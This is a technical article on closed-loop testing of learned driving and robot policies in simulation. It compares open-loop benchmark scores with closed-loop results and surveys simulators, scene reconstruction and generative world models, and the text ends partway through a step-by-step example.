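# Closed-loop testing of learned decision-making in simulated environments

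## What a closed-loop test consists of

Closed-loop testing evaluates a decision-making system by letting it act in an environment that responds to its actions. The system receives an observation and chooses an action, which changes what it observes next. Engineers test autopilots and brake controllers this way. They now also test systems that learn their behaviour from data, including driving models, robot controllers, and agents built on large language models, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Any such system is a policy, which maps observations to actions, and the policy under test is the one the tester wants to evaluate.

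In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the policy a series of recorded situations and scores its outputs, often by their distance from what a human did at the same moment. The policy's outputs don't affect which situation comes next, because the sequence is already recorded.

Most closed-loop tests run in simulation for reasons of safety and cost. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that real-world testing can be too dangerous while a system is still under development. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that driving enough kilometres to demonstrate the safety of highly automated cars is uneconomic, and they propose deliberately varying the driving situations.

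### The parts, in one example

A closed-loop test of an automated car has four parts: the policy, an environment model, a scenario and an oracle. In the example used here, the car has to brake for a pedestrian on a straight, dry road. The car is 2 m wide and approaches at a constant speed $v$. When its front is a distance $d$ from the pedestrian's crossing line, the pedestrian sets off at speed $w$ from a point 3 m from the near edge of the car's path. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no official protocol.

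The policy may have several components. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical driving system in which a perception system estimates where the obstacles are, a path planner uses the estimate to make a short-term plan, and a tracking controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Other designs replace the whole chain with a single neural network. The difference matters little for the test, because both designs take in observations and output actions.

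The environment model computes the next situation from the current one and the policy's action, and the simulator is the software that runs it. For a car, the model has to cover how the vehicle moves, what the sensors output, and what the other actors do. Developers can write these parts by hand, learn them from data, or mix the two. Because the parts affect one another, Tuncali and colleagues warn against leaving the sensors out or simplifying them heavily. In their example, the effective range of a roof-mounted sensor platform changes when the vehicle turns hard, an effect that a model treating motion and sensing separately would miss.

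A scenario is the set of initial conditions and parameter values that define one test run. Menzel and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario gives ranges, for example $v$ between 5 and 20 m/s, $d$ between 10 and 60 m and $w$ between 0.5 and 3 m/s. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as $v = 10$ m/s, $d = 30$ m and $w = 1.5$ m/s. A simulator can run and repeat a test only at this concrete level. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a collection of scenarios derived from motorway recordings, explains that a concrete scenario still leaves the outcome open because it does not specify the behaviour of the vehicle under test.

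The oracle is the rule that determines whether a run passes or fails. According to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), a scenario with pass/fail criteria is a test case in the terminology of the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448. In the pedestrian example, the oracle measures the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian over the whole run and passes the run if that distance is at least 1 m. Corso and colleagues describe this miss distance as a common choice for collision avoidance. Unlike a yes-or-no collision check, it also shows how close a run came to a collision.

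This oracle applies to the trajectory of the car and pedestrian together, so nobody can evaluate it from the policy's outputs alone. A car that never moves always passes, so testers also require that something good happen. One example in Corso and colleagues' survey is that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a crude policy brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the pedestrian steps into the car's path, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.1 s. In the concrete scenario above, the pedestrian reaches the path after 2 s, when the car has covered 20 m and has 10 m left. The next cycle runs as follows.

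1. **Observe.** The sensor model produces what the car's sensors would deliver from 10 m away, perhaps a camera image, perhaps a list of objects with positions.
2. **Act.** The policy returns its action: brake at 8 m/s².
3. **Update the world.** The motion model lowers the speed from 10 to 9.2 m/s and moves the car 0.96 m forward. The pedestrian model moves the pedestrian 0.15 m further into the road.
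4. **Observe again.** The sensor model produces a new observation from 9.04 m away, and the policy has to act on that one.

The car stops 6.25 m after it began to brake, 3.75 m short of the crossing line, and the run passes.

If the policy brakes half as hard, at 4 m/s², the car is only 2 cm further along after one cycle than it was with the harder braking. Hardly any single-step score would detect that difference. But each later step then starts from a slightly higher speed and a slightly shorter gap. The car reaches the crossing line at about 4.5 m/s and misses the pedestrian by about 7 cm. The oracle fails the run, although a check for collisions alone would have passed it. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s instead of 1.5, the car hits the pedestrian at about 5.6 m/s under the same policy.

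Suppose a recording of the same encounter shows a human driver who began to brake gently, at 3 m/s², one second after the pedestrian set off, and stopped 3.3 m short of the line. An open-loop test on this recording marks the hard-braking policy down at ten consecutive steps where the driver was braking and the policy was not. In closed loop, that policy stops with slightly more room than the driver had. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the fact that open-loop metrics often penalise valid alternatives as one of the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree.

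An open-loop test on the recording also doesn't show the consequences of acting late. Two seconds in, the recorded driver has already slowed to 7 m/s, with 11.5 m to go. If the policy had been driving, its lateness would have left the car at 10 m/s with 10 m to go, a state the open-loop test never presents. If the policy hesitates for another 0.3 s, the clearance in the closed-loop test falls from 3.75 m to about 0.8 m and the run fails. In the open-loop test, the same hesitation adds three mismatched steps.

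Some tests close the loop only partly. In the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark built on real sensor logs, the policy plans once from recorded observations, and the software then simulates the plan for a few seconds. Because the policy gets no feedback from this simulation, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. *DriveE2E* (2025), another driving benchmark, generates new observations from wherever the policy has driven, but it moves the other road users by log replay, so they repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. For any test described as closed-loop, it is therefore useful to check which parts of the world respond to the policy and which are only replayed.

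### Notation

A little notation makes the rest easier to state. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$; in the example, the positions and speeds of car and pedestrian. Write $a_t$ for the action and $\pi$ for the policy, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the probability that it chooses action $a$ in state $s$. (Strictly, the policy receives only what its sensors deliver in state $s$.) The true transition rule $P$ describes how the real world moves on:

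$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The environment model has its own version of this rule, $\hat{P}$, which is the modelled rule. A run lasts $T$ steps, the horizon; at 0.1 s per step, a six-second encounter has $T = 60$. Finally, let $R$ be a score for the whole run, the return. Its average over many runs is the expected return,

$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)\right],$$

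where the starting state $s_0$ comes from the scenario, the actions come from $\pi$ and the later states come from $P$. In many applications $R$ is a sum of rewards, one per step. If $R$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $J$ is just the probability of passing.

A simulated test estimates $J_{\hat{P}}(\pi)$, but the tester wants to know $J_P(\pi)$. The difference between them is the sim-to-real gap. If the policy, the scenarios and the scoring are the same in the simulator as on the road, the gap comes from $\hat{P}$.

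### From model to hardware

Vehicle and aerospace engineers usually start with a fully virtual test and bring in real parts one at a time, in an order described in *Closed-Loop Testing* (Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona, 2019). In a model-in-the-loop test, a model of the system runs against a model of the environment, and the simulation need not run in real time. In a software-in-the-loop test, the real software replaces the model of the system, while the environment stays simulated and may still run slower than real time. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the finished system runs against physical equipment that simulates its surroundings in real time. *Abbreviations*, a glossary from the vehicle-simulation standards body ASAM, also lists vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which uses a real vehicle. If a requirement cannot be verified at one stage, for instance for lack of computing power, Herzner and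 Gonzalez-Arjona defer it to the next. They add that not every system suits every stage and that intermediate forms are common.

A trained network can run in a simulator much as it runs on the car, so for a learned policy the model stage matters mostly for the parts around the network, such as the brake controller. The move to real time matters much more. If the policy needs 0.3 s to compute each action, a software-in-the-loop simulator can pause until the action is ready. On real hardware, the car travels 3 m in that time, which is enough to turn a pass into a fail in the pedestrian example.

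### Feedback, fidelity and the number of conditions

Closed-loop tests are run because of feedback, meaning that a policy's actions affect the situations it meets next. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains how feedback causes trouble for policies trained to imitate people. The training data contains situations produced by an expert's driving, but the policy has to cope with situations produced by its own. If the expert always kept near the centre of the lane, the policy has no example of how to get back from the edge. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained or scored on and those it meets.

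Feedback can also reduce the effect of errors. Tuncali and colleagues point out that closed-loop systems contain mechanisms that tolerate errors, so an attack that fools one learned component may not fool the whole system. If a detector loses a pedestrian for one frame and finds them again in the next, the car's response is delayed by only a tenth of a second. Scores for components or single steps can therefore make the whole system look better or worse than it is.

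Fidelity is how closely the environment model reproduces the aspects of reality that matter for the test's purpose. The colour of the pedestrian's coat may decide the result for a policy that works from camera images, but it is irrelevant to one that receives a list of object positions. Tyre grip matters to both. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² in $\hat{P}$ but only at 5 m/s² on the real road after rain, the clearance on the road is about 0.6 m instead of the simulated 3.75 m, and the simulated pass is wrong.

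Vehicle certification already requires evidence that a simulation is faithful to the real system. AVL, a vehicle-engineering company, writes that electronic stability control can be approved through software- or hardware-in-the-loop simulation only if the vehicle model is good enough to substitute for the real car, and that developers must first validate the model against the car in a range of manoeuvres. According to UN News (2026), new international rules for automated driving systems require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria.

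Even with a perfect simulator, there would be too many possible conditions to test. Ten values for each of the three pedestrian parameters give 1,000 concrete scenarios, without varying the light, the weather or the parked cars, and each further factor multiplies the total. The number grows further when behaviour unfolds over time. Tuncali and colleagues describe a scenario with just two cars, where the one behind uses adaptive cruise control to follow the one in front. The test input is the front driver's acceleration and choice of driving mode at 201 successive moments. In the input sequence they show, the following car hits the one ahead, but nearly all other sequences remain untried. Corso and colleagues observe that safety validation often comes late, when a system is mature and its failures can be extremely rare, so a tester who picks scenarios at random may run a great many without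 finding a failure.

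## Deciding whether recorded data is enough

Recordings are appealing when there are many conditions to test, because an open-loop test needs no simulator and returns the same score every time. Wang, Jiang and colleagues note in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) that a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, takes hours per driving model and gives results that vary from run to run.

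Recorded data also comes from the real world. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, a paper that otherwise criticises open-loop tests. They wrote that simulating raw sensor data and the behaviour of other road users were both open problems, so a closed-loop test inevitably departed from the real world. A recording contains real camera images and real traffic, including complex scenes that are hard to recreate. This argument supports using recorded inputs, but the score still cannot show where the policy's actions would have led.

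### What the score leaves out

An open-loop test does not reveal the distribution shift that causes problems for policies trained by imitation. If such a policy steers slightly towards the edge of the lane, the next recorded frame is still from the expert's position, so the test cannot show whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

Penalizing valid alternatives can even reverse the ranking of two policies. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) gives an example from nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,300 hours of real driving. A rule-based planner got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, but it stayed on the road throughout the closed-loop test. A learned planner predicted the human's lane and got a high open-loop score. In closed loop, it extrapolated its own errors and eventually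 left the road.

Road users in a recording don't react to the policy being tested. Wang and colleagues describe a lane change that cuts closely in front of another car. It looks safe on a recording because the other car keeps to its recorded path, but a real driver might brake or swerve. A policy that keeps well away from everyone also does well on recordings, but in live traffic it may never take a gap and so get stuck.

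Finally, a policy can score well on recorded data while ignoring the road ahead. Most cars keep roughly the same speed and heading over a few seconds, so extrapolating the car's own motion often gives a path close to the recorded one.

### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage an error can do once the policy has to live with the consequences. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability per step that the policy departs from the expert's action, measured on the expert's own situations, as an open-loop test would measure it. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $C$ be the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps. Then for a policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$,

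$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Until its first error, the policy meets only situations that the expert would also have met, so $\varepsilon$ applies. The chance of at least one error during the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After an error, the policy may be in a situation the expert never met, and the open-loop score does not measure how it behaves there. The bound therefore uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most $T$ steps remain, so the bound is $T \times T\varepsilon$.

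If a policy errs at 1% of steps and never recovers from its first error, the chance that it is off course by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$. In a run of 100 steps, or 10 seconds at 0.1 s per step, it spends an expected 37 steps off course. A policy that errs at the same rate but recovers after every error spends an expected 1 step off course. Both policies match the expert at 99% of steps on the recording, so an open-loop test gives them the same score.

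The bound gives 100 steps off course for this case, which is uninformative because the run has only 100 steps. The quadratic growth is easier to see in short runs. The policy that never recovers spends about 0.5 steps off course in a run of 10 and about 2 in a run of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. The growth slows in longer runs because a policy that has already left the course can't leave it again.

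Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) showed that the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$ if the expert could recover from any single mistake at a limited cost. But $\varepsilon$ in that result is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, so the tester has to let the policy act to measure it.

Feedback can also keep errors from accumulating. Suppose a policy pushes the car 1 cm to the left at every step, but also corrects a tenth of any offset it observes from the lane centre. The offset settles at 10 cm. Without the correction, the car would be 1 m off after 100 steps. On a recording of a driver who keeps to the centre, the policy's output is wrong by 1 cm at each of 100 steps, and the test counts all of these errors even though feedback would have limited their combined effect to 10 cm.

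### Scores based on distance from the driver

Early evidence concerns scores that measure how far the policy's output is from the human's. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared the prediction errors of camera-based driving models with how well the same models drove in the CARLA simulator. Two models with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in their driving. Choosing better recordings and error measures improved the correlation considerably, so some of the mismatch came from how error was measured rather than from the lack of closed-loop testing.

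Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, which has open-loop and closed-loop scores that run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures position and heading errors over 8 seconds. The closed-loop score combines safety, progress, comfort and rule-keeping in 15-second simulations in which the planner drives the car. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Dauner and colleagues also used IDM as one of the planners driving the test car.

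| Planner | How it works | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic replayed | Closed-loop, traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned; receives only the route's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned; does not receive the car's own motion | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules; simulates 15 candidate plans and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
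| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed for the first 2 s, with learned corrections after that | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human driver's recorded path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, the planner with the best open-loop score, has no information about other road users. Excluding the hybrid and the human, the open-loop and closed-loop tests rank the remaining six planners in nearly opposite orders. The Spearman rank correlation between their open-loop scores and their closed-loop scores with reacting traffic is about −0.77, where 1 means the same order, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means the reverse order.

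The negative correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores may not hold for planners in general. Adding just PDM-Hybrid to the other six planners cuts it by more than half. nuPlan's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan before it gets a new one, and PDM-Hybrid's learned corrections affect only what comes later. They double the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, without changing the driving. A large part of nuPlan's open-loop score therefore depends on a part of the plan that the car never drives.

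The table also helps separate the effect of missing feedback from the effect of missing reactions. Making the other cars react changes the score by at most 4 points for all seven planners. Letting the planner drive changes the score far more, although it also changes what the score measures. IDM traffic is a crude model of human drivers, so these results are weak evidence about merging or negotiating with real ones.

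Li and colleagues demonstrated the shortcut on nuScenes, a widely used dataset of urban driving. They built a small network, Ego-MLP, whose only inputs are the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a driving command. Its planned positions were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's over the next 3 seconds. UniAD and VAD, two much larger networks that use camera images, had average errors of 0.46 m and 0.37 m when their planners also received the car's own motion, and 1.03 m and 1.25 m when they didn't. Going straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 m, which is less surprising given that 73.9% of the dataset is straight driving.

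When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its perception failed completely but its planning score barely worsened. When they set the car's speed input to 100 m/s, VAD's plans became absurd. They then used the same recordings to count how often planned paths crossed the road boundary. Ego-MLP did worse, at 2.9%, than the larger networks UniAD (1.6%) and VAD (2.5%). Recorded data can therefore reveal some faults that a distance score misses, if the tester chooses a measure that detects them.

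### Scores based on what the plan would lead to

NAVSIM takes up that idea by scoring the simulated outcome of a single 4-second plan, with the other road users on log replay. The score multiplies two gates by a weighted average:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision and $DAC$ for staying in the drivable area. $TTC$ scores keeping enough time before a possible collision, $C$ scores comfort, and $EP$ scores progress along the route. A collision or leaving the drivable area can bring the whole score to zero. Slow driving lowers it much less. A plan that makes only 60% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect still scores 0.83.

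This scoring removes the penalty for choosing a different but acceptable path, but it can still mislead because it evaluates a single plan without feedback. In the pedestrian example, the crude policy detects nobody in its path when the pedestrian sets off, so it plans to continue at 10 m/s. If the car followed that plan, it would reach the crossing line after 3 s, when the pedestrian is 1.5 m into its path, and a NAVSIM-style score would be zero. In closed loop, the policy replans, brakes after 2 s and stops 3.75 m short of the line.

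Wang and colleagues asked how well NAVSIM scores predict results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of interactive scenario in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 methods instead of running their own tests, and found eight with complete scores on both benchmarks.

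For those eight, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90. The older measure, distance error, did far worse. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1 with the driving score, but Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven methods. The seven pairs of values they print give about −0.14, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and the collision gate had the lowest, at 0.45.

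With eight methods, a rough 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.55 to 0.98, so a positive relation is well supported but its strength is uncertain. The order of the components is much more uncertain. The same rough interval for collisions runs from below zero to nearly 0.9, which includes the value for progress. All eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which leaves little variation for a correlation to measure. Excluding one method, SafeDrive, raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to about 0.67.

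Wang and colleagues also found that several simpler formulas, including the plain sum of $DAC$ and $EP$, give exactly the same 0.90. They take this as a sign that some parts of the NAVSIM score add little. The identical result also suggests that eight methods are too few to tell one formula from another.

The correlation is weakest among the best methods, which are the ones a tester will usually be choosing between. Three of the 28 pairs of methods change order between the benchmarks, and all three are among the five methods with the highest NAVSIM scores. The rank correlation within those five is only 0.6. DriveSuprim scores higher than SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM (93.5 against 92.0) but lower on Bench2Drive (83.0 against 89.2). Most of the Bench2Drive results come from single runs, and the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between random seeds.

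The most striking change is SafeDrive's fall from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute it to SafeDrive's caution, arguing that slow driving lowers scores a little in NAVSIM and a lot in closed loop. They suggest that delays can compound. A car that is slightly slow over 4 seconds loses perhaps 2% of its progress score, but on a full route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. This is plausible, but their figures don't support it well in SafeDrive's case. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt both overtook SafeDrive in closed loop, although both had made less progress than it on NAVSIM. The version of the Bench2Drive rules used for these eight methods also counts slow-driving infractions in a separate measure instead of the driving score.

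A larger sample doesn't help much if nearly every policy fails in closed loop. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares 15 vision-language models, which take in images and text, on questions about recorded driving scenes and on 100 closed-loop scenarios. The rank correlation between question scores and driving scores was 0.66 for questions about a single moment, 0.60 for questions that require combining views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about what will happen next. But most of the models ranked can't drive. The best averaged only 12.6 in closed loop, thirteen scored below 6, and seven of those scored below 1.

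### Runs longer than the plan

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive differ in many ways, including their images, scenarios and scoring, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of feedback. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates it better by running the same trained policies through open-loop and closed-loop tests on one platform. In the open-loop test, the car follows the recorded path while the software scores the policy's plans by NAVSIM's rules. In the closed-loop test, the policy drives for 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds, and the result is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average of much the same scores.

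The open-loop score was a useful predictor of closed-loop performance when the simulated time equalled the planning horizon. The correlation fell rapidly in longer runs, as would be expected if errors compounded. The analysis covers only five policies, which is enough to show that the correlation weakens but not to establish how many seconds of driving an open-loop score can usefully predict.

Optimising a policy for an open-loop score can make that score a poor guide to closed-loop performance, even when it is a fair guide for policies trained in other ways. DiffusionDriveV2 extends an earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, by reinforcement learning with an open-loop score as the reward. It scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, but in Zhao and colleagues' closed-loop test with reacting traffic it scored 31.9, against 45.3 for the original.

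The closed-loop result also depends on parts of the system that an open-loop score of the network doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues added a layer that rates each candidate plan for safety over the planning horizon and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. They also corrected for the difference between the simulator's images and real ones. Without retraining, these changes raised DiffusionDrive's score from 45.3 to 62.7 and that of another planner, RAP, from 60.0 to 79.1. Guan and colleagues also list controller details among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree.

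Correcting the images restored much of the lost perception, but that alone did not prevent closed-loop failures. This matters for Li and colleagues' defence of open-loop testing. Unrealistic images do lower closed-loop scores, and testers have to allow for simulator errors. But Zhao and colleagues used the same simulated world for 4-second and 16-second runs, so if unrealistic images were the whole explanation, the open-loop score should predict both about equally well.

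### Adding situations the expert never met

Pseudo-simulation, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is a compromise between testing on recorded data alone and full closed-loop simulation. Before the test, software reconstructs each recorded scene in three dimensions and renders what the car's cameras would have captured from other positions, at other headings and speeds. During the test, the policy plans first from the real recording and then from the synthetic starting points. The synthetic points closest to where the first plan would have taken the car count most towards the score.

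With this method, a policy that drifts towards the edge of the lane has to plan from near the edge, so the test measures recovery, which an ordinary recording can't do. The test needs no step-by-step simulation, and the software can prepare every image in advance. Cao and colleagues reported that its results matched closed-loop results somewhat more closely than those of the best earlier open-loop method. But it checks only one recovery at a time, so it doesn't cover negotiations in which each driver responds to the other, or errors that build up over dozens of replanning steps. The rendered views also lose some of the realism that makes recordings attractive.

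### When recordings suffice

Recorded data is enough when the policy's actions would not change the situations it encounters next in a way that affects the verdict. The clearest cases are checks on a single output, such as whether a detector picks up a pedestrian at 30 m, whether a new software version gives different outputs from the old one, or whether a planned path crosses a kerb. Recordings have the advantage of real sensor data for these checks, and a simulator would only add errors.

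Recordings can be enough to judge claims about driving over a few seconds if the run is no longer than the plan, other road users have no time to respond, and the score measures consequences instead of distance from the human driver. Even then, a bad result should be rechecked if the policy would have replanned in time, as in the pedestrian example. A large distance from the recorded driver is not a reason to reject a policy.

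Recordings can also narrow down a long list of candidate policies, if the tester first checks a representative sample of them in closed loop. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures had a regular relationship within one family of architectures but not across different ones. Zhao and colleagues, citing other studies, are more sceptical that open-loop gains from more data carry over to closed loop. Settling differences as small as those at the top of the NAVSIM table requires a closed-loop run.

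Any claim about collision rates, route completion, recovery from mistakes or interactions with other drivers needs a closed-loop test, as does any policy trained on the open-loop score. Guan and colleagues advise using at least one score from real recordings together with one closed-loop test in which the traffic reacts, since NAVSIM-style scores are only proxy evidence and Bench2Drive results are specific to CARLA. If the two disagree, the tester should look at the individual runs before trusting either score.

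## Choosing or building the environment model

In a closed-loop test, the environment model has to supply a new observation after each action the policy takes, even in situations that no recording covers. The tester chooses how to compute the motion and sensor data of the car or robot under test and, largely separately, how to model the behavior of other road users.

### Motion models with perfect perception

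The environment models that need the least computation produce no images. They keep a map and a list of objects with positions, speeds and sizes, and they pass the list straight to the policy. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) calls such simulators object-level, in contrast to sensor-level simulators, which render camera, lidar or radar output. nuPlan is an object-level simulator.

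To move the tested car, these simulators often use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. For a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$, a steering angle $\delta$ and an acceleration $a$ give

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \quad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \quad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L}, \quad \dot{v} = a.$$

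At each step, the simulator advances these four numbers by a tenth of a second, moves the other road users and gives the policy the new list. A 15-second nuPlan scenario takes 150 such steps. Each step needs so little computation that very large numbers of runs are practical. *CaRL* (2025) trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning on 500 million samples from nuPlan.

The model leaves out most of what makes a real car hard to control. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a simulator and lists delays, friction, suspension, potholes and gravel among the omissions. The simulated car can brake as hard as the tester allows (6 m/s² in NeuroNCAP), even where a real road would be slippery.

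Perfect perception causes a different error. Unless the tester adds noise or blocked views, the simulator's list of objects includes the pedestrian even when a parked van would hide them from a camera. A pass is therefore evidence about planning but not detection, and this setup can't test a policy that needs images.

### Physics engines with rendered sensors

CARLA, BeamNG and Isaac Sim each combine a physics engine with a graphics engine. The tester supplies three-dimensional shapes, surface materials, lights, masses, friction coefficients and sensor specifications. At each step, the physics engine calculates forces and contacts and updates every position. The graphics engine then draws what each camera would capture from its new position. CARLA is designed around city streets and car sensors. BeamNG models vehicles as structures that bend and break, which is useful for testing crash damage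 or handling at the limits of grip. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim is mainly for robots.

The tester can put a parked van, rain or a pedestrian into such a scene and send the car anywhere in it. The main drawback is the work of building the scene. *DriveE2E* recreated 15 junctions in Beijing for CARLA. Its roads come from detailed maps, which were imported into a road editor and corrected against satellite and street-level images. Its buildings come from OpenStreetMap, and its traffic lights were placed by hand. The vehicles are CARLA's stock models, so their sizes don't always match the real ones.

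In robotics, *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work by turning a single video of a scene into a simulation. It estimates depth, cuts out each object, generates a mesh for it and fits the mesh to its place in the scene. It then computes a simpler collision shape for each object and uses a vision-language model to assign a mass and a friction coefficient. Finally, it pushes apart any overlapping objects and exports the scene to a robotics simulator such as Isaac Lab.

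These steps differ in quality. Geometry is visible in the video, and three minutes of tuning per object raised the reconstruction's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.81–0.92 to 0.93–0.99. Mass and friction are not visible, so the model can only estimate them from the object's appearance. If it estimates the mass of a full mug as if it were empty, a weak grip that holds the mug in simulation will slip in reality. For this reason, physics engines typically make errors in contact. They also typically produce images that a policy trained on real cameras may misinterpret.

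### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Software can also learn what a street looks like from a recorded drive. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that gives the colour and density of any point in a scene as seen from any direction. To render a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs and projects them onto the image, which is usually faster. Both methods need only sensor data with known camera positions. Once the scene is reconstructed, the tester can remove a car or move it to another lane.

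NeuroNCAP uses a NeRF to stage near-collisions modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. The testers start from about 20 seconds of real driving, remove the moving vehicles and put one back, on course to hit the tested car in about 4 seconds. In each pass through the loop, the NeRF renders the camera images, the policy plans a path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and the bicycle model moves the car.

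The images get worse as the car leaves the recorded path, because the renderer has to show surfaces that the original cameras captured from another angle or not at all. Ljungbergh and colleagues report visible artefacts after large deviations and when another vehicle is very close. A car in an emergency is likely to be in one or both of these situations. Their renderer also can't handle rain or objects that change shape, so NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians and couldn't run the pedestrian example.

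A crash in a reconstructed scene can come from flawed images or from the policy's planning. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested which by replacing the planner with a simple rule that braked for anything the policy detected less than 2 seconds ahead. Using UniAD's detections, the rule hit a stationary vehicle in 9.6% of runs, while UniAD's own planner, without its collision-avoidance post-processing, hit it in 87.8%. The images were clearly good enough for braking, so most of these crashes came from planning. The test can't identify the cause in the frontal and side scenarios because the rule crashed in all of them, although UniAD did detect the other vehicle in most cases.

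### Generative world models

A generative world model replaces the physics and graphics with a neural network that predicts the next video frames from the previous frames and the policy's action. It learns from recorded video with matching actions, so nobody has to build meshes or guess friction coefficients. But it has no built-in rule that objects persist or that a gripper can't pass through a table, so it reproduces these regularities only as far as it has learned them from the data.

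Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, describe a fairly compact design. One network compresses each image into a small grid of numbers. A second network predicts the next grid from a window of earlier grids and actions, and a decoder turns the predicted grid back into an image. Their model ran at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card and stayed stable for more than 10 minutes.

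Long runs are difficult because the environment model is usually trained to predict each frame from real earlier frames, but during a test it has to predict from its own output. Small flaws in one prediction then make the next one worse. The same kind of distribution shift affects policies trained by imitation. Wang, Syed and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a little noise to the earlier frames in training, so that the model learns to handle imperfect ones.

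Training the model on frames it has generated goes further, but *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a side effect. The robot took each recorded action in a real situation. If training pairs that action with a generated situation that differs slightly from the real one, the model learns to follow actions less closely. A tester might not notice, because the video still looks plausible.

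Jeon and colleagues compromise by letting the model improve its noisy frames by a single step during training and mixing in steps that use only real data. On a small dataset of a robot pushing objects, their model's perceptual error for frames beyond the training length was 0.077, against 0.106 for a model trained only on real earlier frames. Without the steps based on real data, their model's error rose to 0.333.

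### One world-model run, step by step

Jeon and colleagues use their model to test robot arms on household-style tasks. One run works as follows.

1. **Start from a real scene.** The software loads the first images of a real trial from three cameras, two fixed and one on the robot's wrist, together with the arm's joint positions and an instruction in words.
2. **Ask the policy for an action.** The policy receives the images, the joint positions and the instruction. It returns a short sequence of joint velocities and gripper commands.
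3. **Translate the action.** The software adds the commanded velocities to the joint positions and calculates where this puts the robot's hand. The world model receives the hand's position but never the instruction.
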